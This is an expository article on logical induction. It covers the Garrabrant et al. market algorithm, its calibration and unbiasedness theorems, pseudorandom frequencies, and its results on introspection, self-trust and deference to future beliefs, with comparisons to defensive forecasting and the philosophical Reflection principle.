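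The combined order is (0.9 − p) − (p − 0.2) = 1.1 − 2p shares, which is zero when the price p is 55 cents. At that price, the 90-cent trader buys 0.35 shares and the 20-cent trader sells 0.35 shares. Once the proof arrives, each share is worth a dollar, so the 90-cent trader gains 0.35 × $0.45 = $0.1575 and the 20-cent trader loses the same amount.

| Round | Price | Shares traded | Money moved | Left to the 20-cent trader | Left to the 90-cent trader |
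|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.55 | 0.35 | $0.1575 | $0.3425 | $0.6575 |
| 2 | $0.55 | 0.35 | $0.1575 | $0.1850 | $0.8150 |
| 3 | $0.55 | 0.35 | $0.1575 | $0.0275 | $0.9725 |
| 4 | $0.78 | 0.12 | $0.0275 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 5 | $0.90 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |

The price stays at 55 cents for three rounds because the 20-cent trader can still afford its full order. In round 4, it has 2.75 cents left. It would lose 1 − p dollars on each share if the sentence were true, so the budgeter lets it sell only 0.0275/(1 − p) shares. The market maker therefore needs a price at which

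0.9 − p = 0.0275 / (1 − p),

and the solution is about 78 cents. The 20-cent trader loses the rest of its money in that round. From round 5 onwards, the 90-cent trader sets the price alone.

A price of 90 cents is still too low, since every sentence in the series is a theorem. These two traders cannot improve it further, but the full algorithm keeps adding others. If a third trader buys 1 − p shares each round from round 5, the price rises to 95 cents. The 90-cent trader, which improved the prices at first, now keeps them from rising further by selling 0.05 shares each round, and it loses a quarter of a cent each time. After about 400 rounds, it has lost its whole dollar and the price goes to $1.

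The example also leaves out the firm's weights. If the 20-cent trader had four times the weight of the 90-cent trader, the opening price would be 34 cents instead of 55. LIA's early beliefs depend on which traders come first in the list, and that order is arbitrary. In the full algorithm, the market maker also has to price many related sentences at once, and it uses an approximate solution instead of the example's exact one.

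The most important simplification is that proofs arrive immediately. Suppose instead that no proof arrives for a long time. After two rounds at 55 cents, the 90-cent trader has spent 38.5 cents on shares that are worthless in the worst plausible world. In round 3, it can risk only another 11.5 cents, so the budgeter cuts its order and the price falls to about 45 cents. The 90-cent trader cannot trade again with this budget. The 20-cent trader then sets the price at 20 cents, where it stays even after the proofs arrive, because no trader is left to bet against it.

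LIA avoids this trap in two ways. The firm also runs copies of the 90-cent trader with larger budgets but smaller weights. The list also includes more cautious traders, which limit their outstanding bets and wait for proofs before placing more. Garrabrant and colleagues use such a trader to prove that LIA learns to predict theorems. That trader tracks which of its bets the deductive process has settled and never holds more than one unsettled share in total.

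LIA corrects its beliefs because traders that predict badly lose influence while new traders keep joining. No part of the system inspects how the system reasons. The 20-cent trader follows the same rule in round 5 as in round 1, but it has no money left to bet with. Even the trader that compares A with "not not A" only bets on the gap between their prices, without examining how those prices came about. The market maker closes the gap so that the bet does not pay.

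The system does not need to interpret the sentences either. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a theorem prover gives LIA only a series of statements about numbered items, for instance that item 8517 is false or that at least one of items 92305 and 19666 is true.

### The resemblance to learning from experts

Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out in full. Solomonoff induction assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about a stream of observations. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and weight then shifts towards those that predict well. Practical "ensemble" methods in machine learning apply the same idea to a small set of predictors.

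Each expert in Solomonoff induction has to predict the observations, but a trader, LIA's version of an expert, can focus on a single fault in the current prices, such as a gap between the prices of A and "not not A". Garrabrant and colleagues believe that this is part of why the method works, because each trader contributes a small piece of logical knowledge and the prices have to be consistent with all the pieces at once.

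Influence also shifts differently in the market than it does for a Bayesian. A Bayesian who starts with equal trust in a forecaster that always says 0.9 and one that always says 0.2 predicts 0.55, 0.77, 0.87 and 0.89 over the first four rounds as the sentences turn out true. The market price stays at 0.55 for three rounds and then jumps, because a trader keeps its full influence until its money runs short, so the Bayesian would correct this particular error faster.

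*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) places logical induction in a line of market-based learning systems going back to John Holland's "bucket brigade", a method for rule-based programs. In the boundedly rational inductive agent, a later relative of LIA, the highest-bidding trader makes the decision. The paper interprets the main results about LIA and this agent as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that nobody can consistently beat a market because prices already reflect the available information.

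LIA's market maker is closely related to defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes it as a way to make predictions by correcting past mistakes. The forecaster summarises its past errors in a continuous function S(p) of its next forecast p. It predicts 1 if S(1) is at least 0, predicts 0 if S(0) is at most 0, and otherwise searches for a p where S(p) = 0. The market maker can find the price of a single sentence in the same way, with the trader's order in place of S.

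In the simplest example, the forecaster predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, and its score is the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. It can predict 1 whenever past outcomes add up to more than past forecasts, and 0 otherwise, which amounts to repeating the last outcome. After T rounds, the gap is at most 1/T for any sequence.

Forecasts can score well on this measure and still be very bad, because the method corrects only the error that the score measures. If the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the first forecast is 0, then every forecast is wrong, yet the averages agree after every even number of rounds. A trader could exploit these forecasts by buying in odd rounds and selling in even ones. LIA's list contains this trader and every other efficiently computable one, so LIA's prices have to correct for all the patterns that such traders can exploit.

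Traders also differ from ordinary experts in that their orders depend on the price the market maker is about to set. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) calls experts like this "second-guessing" experts. One example is an expert that makes a person's forecasts less extreme because they tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Vovk showed that defensive forecasting can handle such experts if their advice is a continuous function of the learner's forecast, the same condition that LIA places on traders. The learner's total loss is then at most the best expert's total loss plus an amount that depends on the number of experts.

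In these forecasting problems, the outcome arrives after each prediction, so the forecaster always knows its past errors. But LIA may have to wait a very long time for a proof, and independent sentences are never proved. The budgeter therefore has to judge each trader by how it would do in the worst plausible world.

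## What calibration is guaranteed

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities match the frequency of truth infinitely often. On some sequences of sentences, they also miss it badly infinitely often, even though LIA's prices respond to every error that an efficient trader can profit from. The match lasts if the frequency of truth settles down, or if the answers to earlier questions become available before the next prediction is due.

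### An error that keeps returning to zero

The calibration theorems apply to any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out in polynomial time, as long as every sentence is decidable. They concern Pₙ(φₙ), the probability that the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, which may be long before the deductive process proves or disproves φₙ.

To test calibration at 80 percent, one can collect the sentences whose prices fall in an interval such as 0.79 to 0.81. A sentence counts fully if its price is well inside the interval, partially if it is near either end, and not at all if it is outside. The proofs need this gradual weighting because traders' orders have to vary continuously with prices.

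The first theorem, *recurring calibration*, applies when the prices fall between a and b often enough that the collection grows without limit. As the days go by, the fraction of the collected sentences that are true either converges to a number from a to b or, if it never converges, still has a limit point in that range.

A *limit point* of a sequence is a number that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The sequence 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … has two limit points, 0.1 and 0.9, but no limit. The theorem therefore allows the fraction of true sentences, among those to which a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80 percent, to climb to 95 percent, fall to 40 percent and keep repeating this, provided it returns to about 80 percent each time. The theorem doesn't limit how long the fraction can stay far from 80 percent.

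### Why calibration alone is weak

Perfect calibration does not show that a reasoner's probabilities are good. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner can cheat by assigning 80 percent to claims it is sure are true. Suppose it has given 80 percent to 100 claims, of which only 70 are true. If it also gives 80 percent to 50 claims it knows are true, 120 of the 150 are true, which is exactly 80 percent.

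An honest forecaster can be well calibrated and nearly useless. If it rains every other day, someone who always forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain is well calibrated. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, argue that calibration cannot identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as desired. They prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The constant forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25, nearly all of it from the refinement score. Someone who forecasts 100 percent on the wet days and 0 percent on the dry ones scores 0.

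Garrabrant and colleagues deal with the weakness by testing many more groups of sentences. A rule for choosing a group gives each sentence φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The rule has to run in polynomial time, it may depend continuously on the prices so far, and its weights must add up to infinity. If tᵢ is 1 when φᵢ is true and 0 when it is false, the bias of the prices on this group up to day n is

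Bₙ = Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run from i = 1 to n. A negative bias means that the prices have been too low on average. The second theorem, *recurring unbiasedness*, is that 0 is a limit point of Bₙ for every such rule. If the bias converges, it therefore converges to 0.

Recurring calibration follows if the rule selects the sentences priced between a and b. Their average price lies in that range, and the fraction of them that are true equals this average minus the bias, which keeps returning to 0.

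The added groups rule out some prices that are well calibrated overall. Suppose φₙ is true for every odd n and false for every even n. A market that prices all of these sentences at 50 cents is well calibrated, but its bias on the odd-numbered sentences is −0.5 every day. Since 0 is not a limit point of that sequence, no logical inductor can keep such prices. The theorem also rules out always pricing a group of true sentences at 80 cents if an efficient rule can pick them out, because their bias would stay at −0.2.

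The proof also shows why the theorem guarantees only a limit point. Suppose the bias eventually stayed at least some fixed distance from 0. Each new sentence moves the average less than the ones before, so the bias would eventually be unable to cross that gap and would stay on one side of 0. Say the sentences are underpriced by at least 2ε dollars on average from some day on. For each large k, a trader could start on day k and buy small fractions of shares in the group until it had bought one share in total. Each of these traders eventually makes at least ε dollars, and a trader that combines their strategies exploits the market.

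This argument fails if the bias keeps crossing 0. The trader might then do most of its buying just before a long run of false sentences.

### Clusters of sentences that are true or false together

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the swings continue forever, even though the reasoner's probabilities are right. They group the sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in cluster k is equivalent to the claim that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even.

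Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. In its usual form, Ack(1, 1), Ack(2, 2) and Ack(3, 3) are 3, 7 and 61, but Ack(4, 4) is too large for anyone to write out in decimal. A program can easily write a sentence about that digit, but no known method can find the digit in a reasonable time. The sensible probability for each sentence is therefore 50 percent.

Suppose a reasoner assigns 50 percent to all of them, and the first six clusters turn out as follows.

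| Cluster | Sentences | Outcome | Sentences so far | True so far | Fraction true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 111 | 101 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 1,111 | 1,101 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 11,111 | 1,101 | 9.9% |
| 6 | 100,000 | true | 111,111 | 101,101 | 91.0% |

Each new cluster makes up just over 90 percent of all the sentences so far, so the fraction of truths is above 90 percent after every true cluster and below 10 percent after every false one. The reasoner looks well calibrated only when the fraction passes through 50 percent, which happens 1,091 sentences into cluster 5 and 8,909 sentences into cluster 6. These crossings are enough to satisfy both theorems.

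Garrabrant and colleagues reject the idea of correcting for the clusters by checking conditional probabilities, such as the probability of φₙ given the truth values of all the sentences before it. Their reason is that the probability of φₙ itself is usually what matters. The first n − 1 sentences have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of truth values, which is more than a million for n = 21. Calculating the probability of φₙ from all those conditional probabilities would add up so many small errors that the answer would be useless.

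The same pattern makes other scoring methods unreliable. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) describes a forecaster who predicts a fair coin toss once, then a second toss ten times, then a third a hundred times, and sees each result only after making all the predictions about it. Each prediction is scored by its squared error, so the best forecast is always 50 percent, which loses 0.25 points per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses 1 point on each prediction about a toss that lands tails and nothing on the others. After any toss that lands heads, the gambler's average loss over all predictions so far is at most 0.1, so the gambler has a better average than the best forecaster about half the time.

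Giving later predictions less weight would fix this example, but the problem returns if the clusters grow faster, for instance if forecasters must predict the kth toss 10 to the power 10ᵏ times. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compare forecasters on a subset of predictions in which each is made after the previous one's result is known. The gambler then gets one bet per toss and cannot win back all its losses with a single lucky result.

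### When the answers arrive in time

"Logical Induction" uses the same idea to prove *unbiasedness from feedback*. Here the bias converges to 0, so it eventually stays near 0 instead of just returning there.

The theorem requires a rule that selects sentences only on certain days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, spaced far enough apart for a program to determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one is selected. More precisely, the time needed to compute whether the sentence from day f(n) is true must be at most proportional to f(n + 1).

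The selected days can be very far apart. If settling φₙ takes about 2ⁿ steps, the rule could select sentences on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The next selected day would be 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. The theorem still covers infinitely many sentences in this case, but not the ones in between.

To prove the theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that starts with a dollar and bets that the selected sentences are priced too low. On each selected day, it invests a small fixed fraction of its current wealth, scaled by the sentence's weight, and it sells on the next selected day. By then a polynomial-time program has had time to compute whether the sentence is true, so a logical inductor's price must be close to 0 or 1, whichever is correct. The trader never loses more than its original dollar because it bets only a fraction of what it has.

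Its gains compound. If the bias fell below −3ε infinitely often, then on those occasions the trader's wealth would be at least a constant times

exp(ε² × total weight so far),

which grows without limit. The trader would therefore exploit the market even if the bias swung back to 0 in between. A trader betting on a whole cluster cannot do this, because it has to commit its money before it learns whether any of its bets were good.

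For the clusters, a suitable rule would choose one sentence, wait long enough for a program to compute its digit, and then choose another from a much later cluster. The prices are unbiased on this sparse selection, even though the average over all the sentences keeps swinging.

### Sequences that look random

The theorems so far concern averages, which can be right while individual prices are wrong. If a tenth of the sentences are true, prices that alternate between 0 and 20 cents have the right average. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for sequences with no pattern the reasoner could use.

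*Logical Induction* uses the example of the sequence of claims "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7". These digits are not random, but they may look random to a reasoner that cannot compute them. A sequence of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences converges to p in every infinite group that an efficient rule can pick out, including rules that use the reasoner's own prices.

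For such a sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. This theorem is called *learning pseudorandom frequencies*. If the Ackermann digits are pseudorandom in this sense and a tenth of them are 7, then for all sufficiently large n, a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n is close to 10 cents. The price of each claim still goes to $0 or $1 once the reasoner has had time to settle it.

Suppose the prices kept dropping below 8 cents instead. A trader that never holds more than one unsettled share could buy whenever the price is below 9 cents. Its purchases are a group picked out by an efficient rule, so about 10 percent of its shares pay a dollar. It therefore gains at least a cent per share on average and exploits the market. Another trader could sell if the prices kept rising above 12 cents.

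As a special case, if every sentence in a sequence is a theorem, then every group of those sentences is true with frequency 1, so their prices converge to a dollar.

The result for π assumes that no efficient rule can predict which digits at Ackermann positions are 7s. Nobody has proved this, or even that a tenth of all the digits of π are 7s. If such a rule exists, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect it instead of staying at 10 cents.

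The clusters are not pseudorandom under this definition, because the fraction of truths never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem, *learning varied pseudorandom frequencies*, which uses only "patient" rules as tests. For every day n, the total weight that a patient rule gives to the sentences from day n to a later day f(n) never exceeds a fixed constant. If f(n) is late enough for a program to have settled φₙ by then, the rule has to spread its weight over many clusters. With a constant of 5, even a cluster of a billion sentences can have a total weight of at most 5.

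If nobody can efficiently predict whether the relevant digits are even, every patient rule puts half its weight on true sentences, and a logical inductor's probabilities for the sentences in the clusters converge to 50 percent. Those probabilities become right even though the inductor's calibration record at 50 percent looks very poor most of the time.

The frequency can also vary from one sentence to the next. If the digits of π are unpredictable, the claim "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is smaller than the last digit of n" should have a probability of 30 percent when n ends in 3 and 80 percent when n ends in 8. A logical inductor learns to assign these probabilities.

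### Older results on calibration

Statisticians had studied calibration for decades, mostly using weather forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a coherent forecaster who learns each day whether the previous day's forecast came true. He proves that this forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any test group of days, if each day is chosen using only what the forecaster knew the day before. These groups resemble the ones in recurring unbiasedness, except that Dawid doesn't limit the computing time needed to choose them.

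Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. Even if the maximum is above it on 80 percent of days for years, a coherent forecaster must dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated. Dawid concluded that correcting sequential forecasts in response to a bad record is incoherent, and that this counted against coherence as a universal standard.

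The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the article, did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable. A complete set of coherent beliefs already includes how the forecaster would respond to every possible record, so Kadane asked why the record should be a reason to change them. He also pointed out that coherence requires little, since even someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

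Dawid's theorem is about what the forecaster expects, which may differ from the actual weather, while the theorems about logical induction are about which sentences are actually true. A logical inductor's prices are not coherent on any given day, so it does not face Dawid's conflict. If its 80-cent sentences keep turning out true only 60 percent of the time, traders can profit by selling them until the price changes.

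Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that a coherent forecaster could be well calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none could. For any forecaster, it describes weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast chance of rain is x, the actual chance is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. It then rains on 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and on 20 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast. No value of x gives an actual chance equal to x, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every forecast it keeps using. This is true even of a forecaster with unlimited computing power.

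*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, even in a game where Nature picks the outcomes to prevent this. If the forecaster is not allowed to randomise, Nature can always succeed. In an example from *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022), the forecaster announces a 30 percent or 60 percent chance of rain with equal probability. An opponent who has to act without seeing the announcement cannot make it rain only when the forecast is low.

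Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that randomised methods achieve this kind of calibration with an error proportional to 1/√T after T forecasts. They also prove that this rate cannot be improved in general. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

Oakes's construction has a counterpart in arithmetic, since a sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A logical inductor sets its prices without randomising, yet recurring calibration still holds for a sequence of such sentences. This is possible because the test groups have soft edges. No efficient continuous rule can separate two prices that are close enough together, so a price that moves slightly above and below 50 cents can have the same effect as a random choice.

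Foster and Vohra's forecaster also learns each outcome before making the next forecast. With feedback that fast, a forecaster who learned that the first sentence of a cluster was true could predict all the others with certainty.

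## What the reasoner believes about its own present and future beliefs

Arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the program that sets a logical inductor's prices. An arithmetical sentence can therefore be about what the reasoner believes today or will believe in a year, and the reasoner has to price it like any other. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the reasoner knows its current prices almost exactly and defers to its later ones. This deference matters for self-correction because a reasoner that expected its revisions to make its beliefs worse would have no reason to go on thinking.

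### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Someone who trusts their own proofs would like to say in advance, "If I ever prove A, then A is true." A formal theory such as Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about itself for every A. Let A be the sentence "0 = 1". Peano arithmetic refutes that sentence, so "if Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that the theory never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

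Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955 about whether a theory can prove that its own proofs are reliable. A theory can prove "if A is provable in this theory, then A" only when it can already prove A.

Garrabrant and colleagues ask for a weaker kind of trust, based on high probability instead of proof. The reasoner should think a sentence is probably true if it will later consider the sentence very likely. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out.

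### Trust in the axioms

A logical inductor that works from Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, but it becomes nearly certain of every limited version of the claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, one such version is the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols". If arithmetic is consistent, the probability that the inductor assigns to this sentence on day n converges to 1 as n grows. If f(n) is the Ackermann function Ack(n, n), for example, the sentence soon covers proofs too long for anyone to write down.

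Each of these sentences is a theorem, because a program could in principle check every proof up to the given length. The sentences are also easy to write out in order, and a logical inductor learns to price any such sequence of theorems near $1.

A logical inductor can also come to trust other theories, even ones stronger than the theory it starts from. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, in which mathematicians can do almost all of their work, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If set theory is itself consistent, a logical inductor that starts from arithmetic alone still comes to believe that no proof in set theory, up to any computable length, reaches a contradiction.

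A much cruder program could do this too, by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But that program would be wrong about an inconsistent theory for as long as the contradiction stayed hidden. With a logical inductor, if a program can efficiently list a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" converges to $1, even if the shortest contradictions are much too long to find by day n.

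The unlimited claim that arithmetic is consistent is independent of Peano arithmetic, so its price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. No theorem establishes that this number is high. Some models of arithmetic contain extra "non-standard" numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, and in some of these models an extra number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction. The deductive process never rules out such models, so the reasoner always gives them some probability.

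If arithmetic is consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one will run forever, but arithmetic cannot prove that it will. For every computable function f, the probability the reasoner assigns to "the program halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0 as n grows, while the probability it assigns to "the program eventually halts" stays above some fixed positive number.

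### Knowing its own prices

The *introspection* theorem concerns the reasoner's beliefs about its own prices. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out in polynomial time, and consider the claim "today's price of φₙ is between 60 and 80 cents". The reasoner becomes nearly certain of this claim on days when it is true by at least a small margin, and nearly certain that it is false on days when it is false by at least that margin. The margin can shrink to zero over time.

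Suppose the margin on some late day is 1 cent. If φₙ costs 70 cents, the reasoner is nearly sure that its price is between 60 and 80 cents. If φₙ costs 50 cents, the reasoner is nearly sure that its price is outside that range. If φₙ costs 60.5 cents, the price is within 1 cent of the boundary, so the theorem doesn't guarantee either result.

The reasoner forms beliefs about its own beliefs through the same trading that produces its other beliefs. Traders' orders can depend on today's prices, so when φₙ costs 70 cents, a trader can buy shares in a true claim about that price whenever they cost noticeably less than a dollar. The margin is needed because orders must vary continuously with prices. Early on, the reasoner can still be badly wrong about its own prices, because it may not yet have learned how sentences like φₙ are related to sentences about their prices.

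The margin also prevents a contradiction. For each n, there is a sentence χₙ, similar to the liar sentence "this sentence is false", that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If its price were 70 cents, χₙ would be true, and by introspection the reasoner would be nearly certain of that, so the price should be close to $1. If its price were 90 cents, χₙ would be false and the price should be close to $0. Only a price very near 80 cents avoids the conflict, and the price of χₙ on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows. This theorem, called *paradox resistance*, holds for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

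Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to a person whose friend can read their beliefs with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks about the claim "at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 percent". Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true. By 10 a.m., the person's probability is so close to 80 percent that they can't tell which side of it the scanner will show, though they think the lower side is 80 percent likely.

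The price of χₙ is slightly below 80 cents on some days and slightly above on others. The fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning to 80 percent, as recurring unbiasedness requires. After day n, a program can recompute that day's price of χₙ and compare it with 80 cents, so the later price of χₙ goes to $0 or $1.

### Today's estimate of a later price

To say what the reasoner expects of its future beliefs, Garrabrant and colleagues first have to define an expected value for a quantity that the axioms determine but the reasoner has not yet computed. The price of a sentence on a later day is one such quantity. If X is always between 0 and 1, its expected value on day n is

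Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · Σ Pₙ("X > i/n"),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1.

Suppose that on day 10 the reasoner thinks a later price X is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The formula averages the prices of the ten claims "X > 0", "X > 0.1" and so on to "X > 0.9". The first three are true either way, so each has a price of 1. The next six are true only if X is 0.9, so each has a price of 0.5. The last is false either way and has a price of 0. The average is 0.6, which is also the ordinary expected value, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3.

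The definition averages prices instead of adding up each possible value times its probability, because an early reasoner may not have learned that X has only one value. If it were sure both that X is 0.9 and that X is 0.3, that sum would be 1.2, even though X is at most 1. An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1.

If the reasoner expects the later price of a sentence to be 0.6 on average, its price today should also be 0.6. To state this as a theorem, let f be a rule that assigns to each day n a later day m = f(n), such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. A program must be able to compute m in time polynomial in m. The theorem, called *no expected net update*, is

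Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)"),

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides goes to zero as n grows. A more general version, *expected future expectations*, says the same about quantities:

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)").

A trader could profit if the first relation kept failing. Suppose the reasoner prices φ at 50 cents today but expects to price it at 60 cents later. The trader buys one share of φ for 50 cents and sells a tenth of a share in each of the ten claims about the later price, for 60 cents in all, leaving it 10 cents.

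| Later price of φ | Received for the share of φ | Owed on the ten claims | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 90 cents | 90 cents | 10 cents |
| 30 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents | 10 cents |

The trader keeps the 10 cents in both cases. If gaps of this size kept appearing, it could exploit the market by opening one such bet at a time.

Under ordinary probability theory, a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer must already believe it today (the example is from Garrabrant and colleagues). A logical inductor obeys a version of this law when its beliefs change because it has had more time to think.

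The reasoner's beliefs can still change a great deal. In the example, the price of 60 cents will move by 30 cents whatever happens. The theorem rules out only changes whose average direction the reasoner could have predicted. This condition can also be used to test the probabilities that language models state.

### From stable beliefs to self-trust

A reasoner's current probability for a statement can equal the probability it expects to assign later, even if it has no confidence in its future self. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that it will later find out whether φ is true. It is also sure that it will then react insanely, assigning φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as its current probability, although it expects to become certain of the wrong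 answer.

Trust has to connect the later belief with the truth of the sentence. A natural way to write this is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If the reasoner supposes that its future self will give φ a probability above p, it should give φ a probability of at least p under that supposition. The reasoner with the insane future self fails this test because it concludes that φ is false when it supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9.

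But no good reasoner can satisfy this formula for every sentence. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below p". Given that the later probability will be above p, φ is false, so the reasoner's present probability for φ should be close to 0, but the formula requires it to be at least p. In this case the present reasoner is right to disagree with its future self, because it is supposing that the later probability is above p, and its future self cannot use that fact without changing the probability.

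The theorem that logical inductors satisfy therefore uses a gradual test of whether the later price exceeds p. Let S be 0 if the later price is at most p and 1 if it is at least p + δ, with a steady increase in between. The width δ is positive but can shrink over time. Let T be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The *self-trust* theorem is

Eₙ(T · S) ≳ p · Eₙ(S),

where ≳ means that the left side can fall short of the right only by an amount that goes to zero.

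In the example with later prices of 0.9 and 0.3, take p = 0.8 and a small δ. S is 1 if the later price is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.3, so its expected value is 0.5. The reasoner must then give a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, up to the vanishing error, to φ being true and its later price being 0.9. Dividing by 0.5 gives a probability of at least 0.8 for φ, given that the later price will be 0.9. This bound approaches 0.9 as p is raised towards 0.9.

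For the insane future self, with p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the left side is 0 because φ is never true when the later price is high, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The theorem therefore rules out a logical inductor that keeps expecting such a future self.

The inequality still holds when φ says that its own later price will be below 50 cents. By day m that price is extremely close to 50 cents. For p = 0.45, S is 1 once δ is small, and the reasoner believes φ to about degree 0.5, which is more than the required 0.45. For p = 0.5, the later price exceeds the threshold by so little, if at all, that S is close to 0, and so are both sides of the inequality.

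The theorem allows a vanishing error, though, so self-trust is a strong guarantee only for changes of mind that the reasoner considers reasonably likely. If the reasoner thinks its later price is very unlikely to exceed p, both sides of the inequality are close to 0 and the theorem requires almost nothing. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a thousand to ever believing φ to degree 0.95, and the permitted error that day is also one in a thousand. It could then dismiss that later belief as a mistake without violating the inequality.

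### Reflection and deference

Philosophers had debated a similar principle for decades. In "Belief and the Will", Bas van Fraassen argued for a rule he called Reflection. If I suppose that my later credence in A will be exactly r, my credence in A now should be r:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

van Fraassen (1995), replying to critics, notes that most of their counterexamples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that his beliefs would become unreliable when he heard the sirens. It would be a mistake for him to adopt, in advance, the opinions that he expects their song to produce. According to Spohn (2023), it is by now well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

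Ulysses doubts his future self because something will impair his judgment, but a reasoner should violate Reflection on the self-referring sentence even if its future self works perfectly.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) trace a related failure to what they call modesty. They count a better-informed person, the objective chances, or one's own later credences as possible experts. An expert is modest if it assigns a probability below 1 to its own opinions being the expert ones.

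One example has two possibilities, a and b. The expert's credence in a is 0.7 if a is true and 0.4 if b is true. Someone who knows this and learns that the expert's credence in a is 0.7 should therefore be certain of a, but the Reflection principle would set their credence at only 0.7. A logical inductor is modest in much the same way, meaning that it is uncertain about its own credences. It assigns a probability of only about 80 percent to a sentence which states that the sentence's own current price is below 80 cents.

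Under New Reflection, a popular repair, people should adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that its opinions are the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues object that this allows deference to an anti-expert, a milder version of the insane future self. Suppose the expert gives 0.2 to whichever of a and b is true and 0.8 to the other, while I give 0.5 to each. If the expert learned which opinions were the expert ones, it would know which possibility was true, so New Reflection is satisfied. My credence in a also equals the credence I expect the expert to have on average, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Yet if I had to bet a dollar on a or b and let the expert choose, I would be sure to lose.

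Deference also doesn't require my credence to match my average estimate of the expert's. Suppose exactly one of a and b is true, and I give each a credence of 0.5. If the expert gives 0.9 to a when a is true and 0.8 to b when b is true, I should gladly let it decide for me. But my average estimate of its credence in a is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which differs from my own 0.5.

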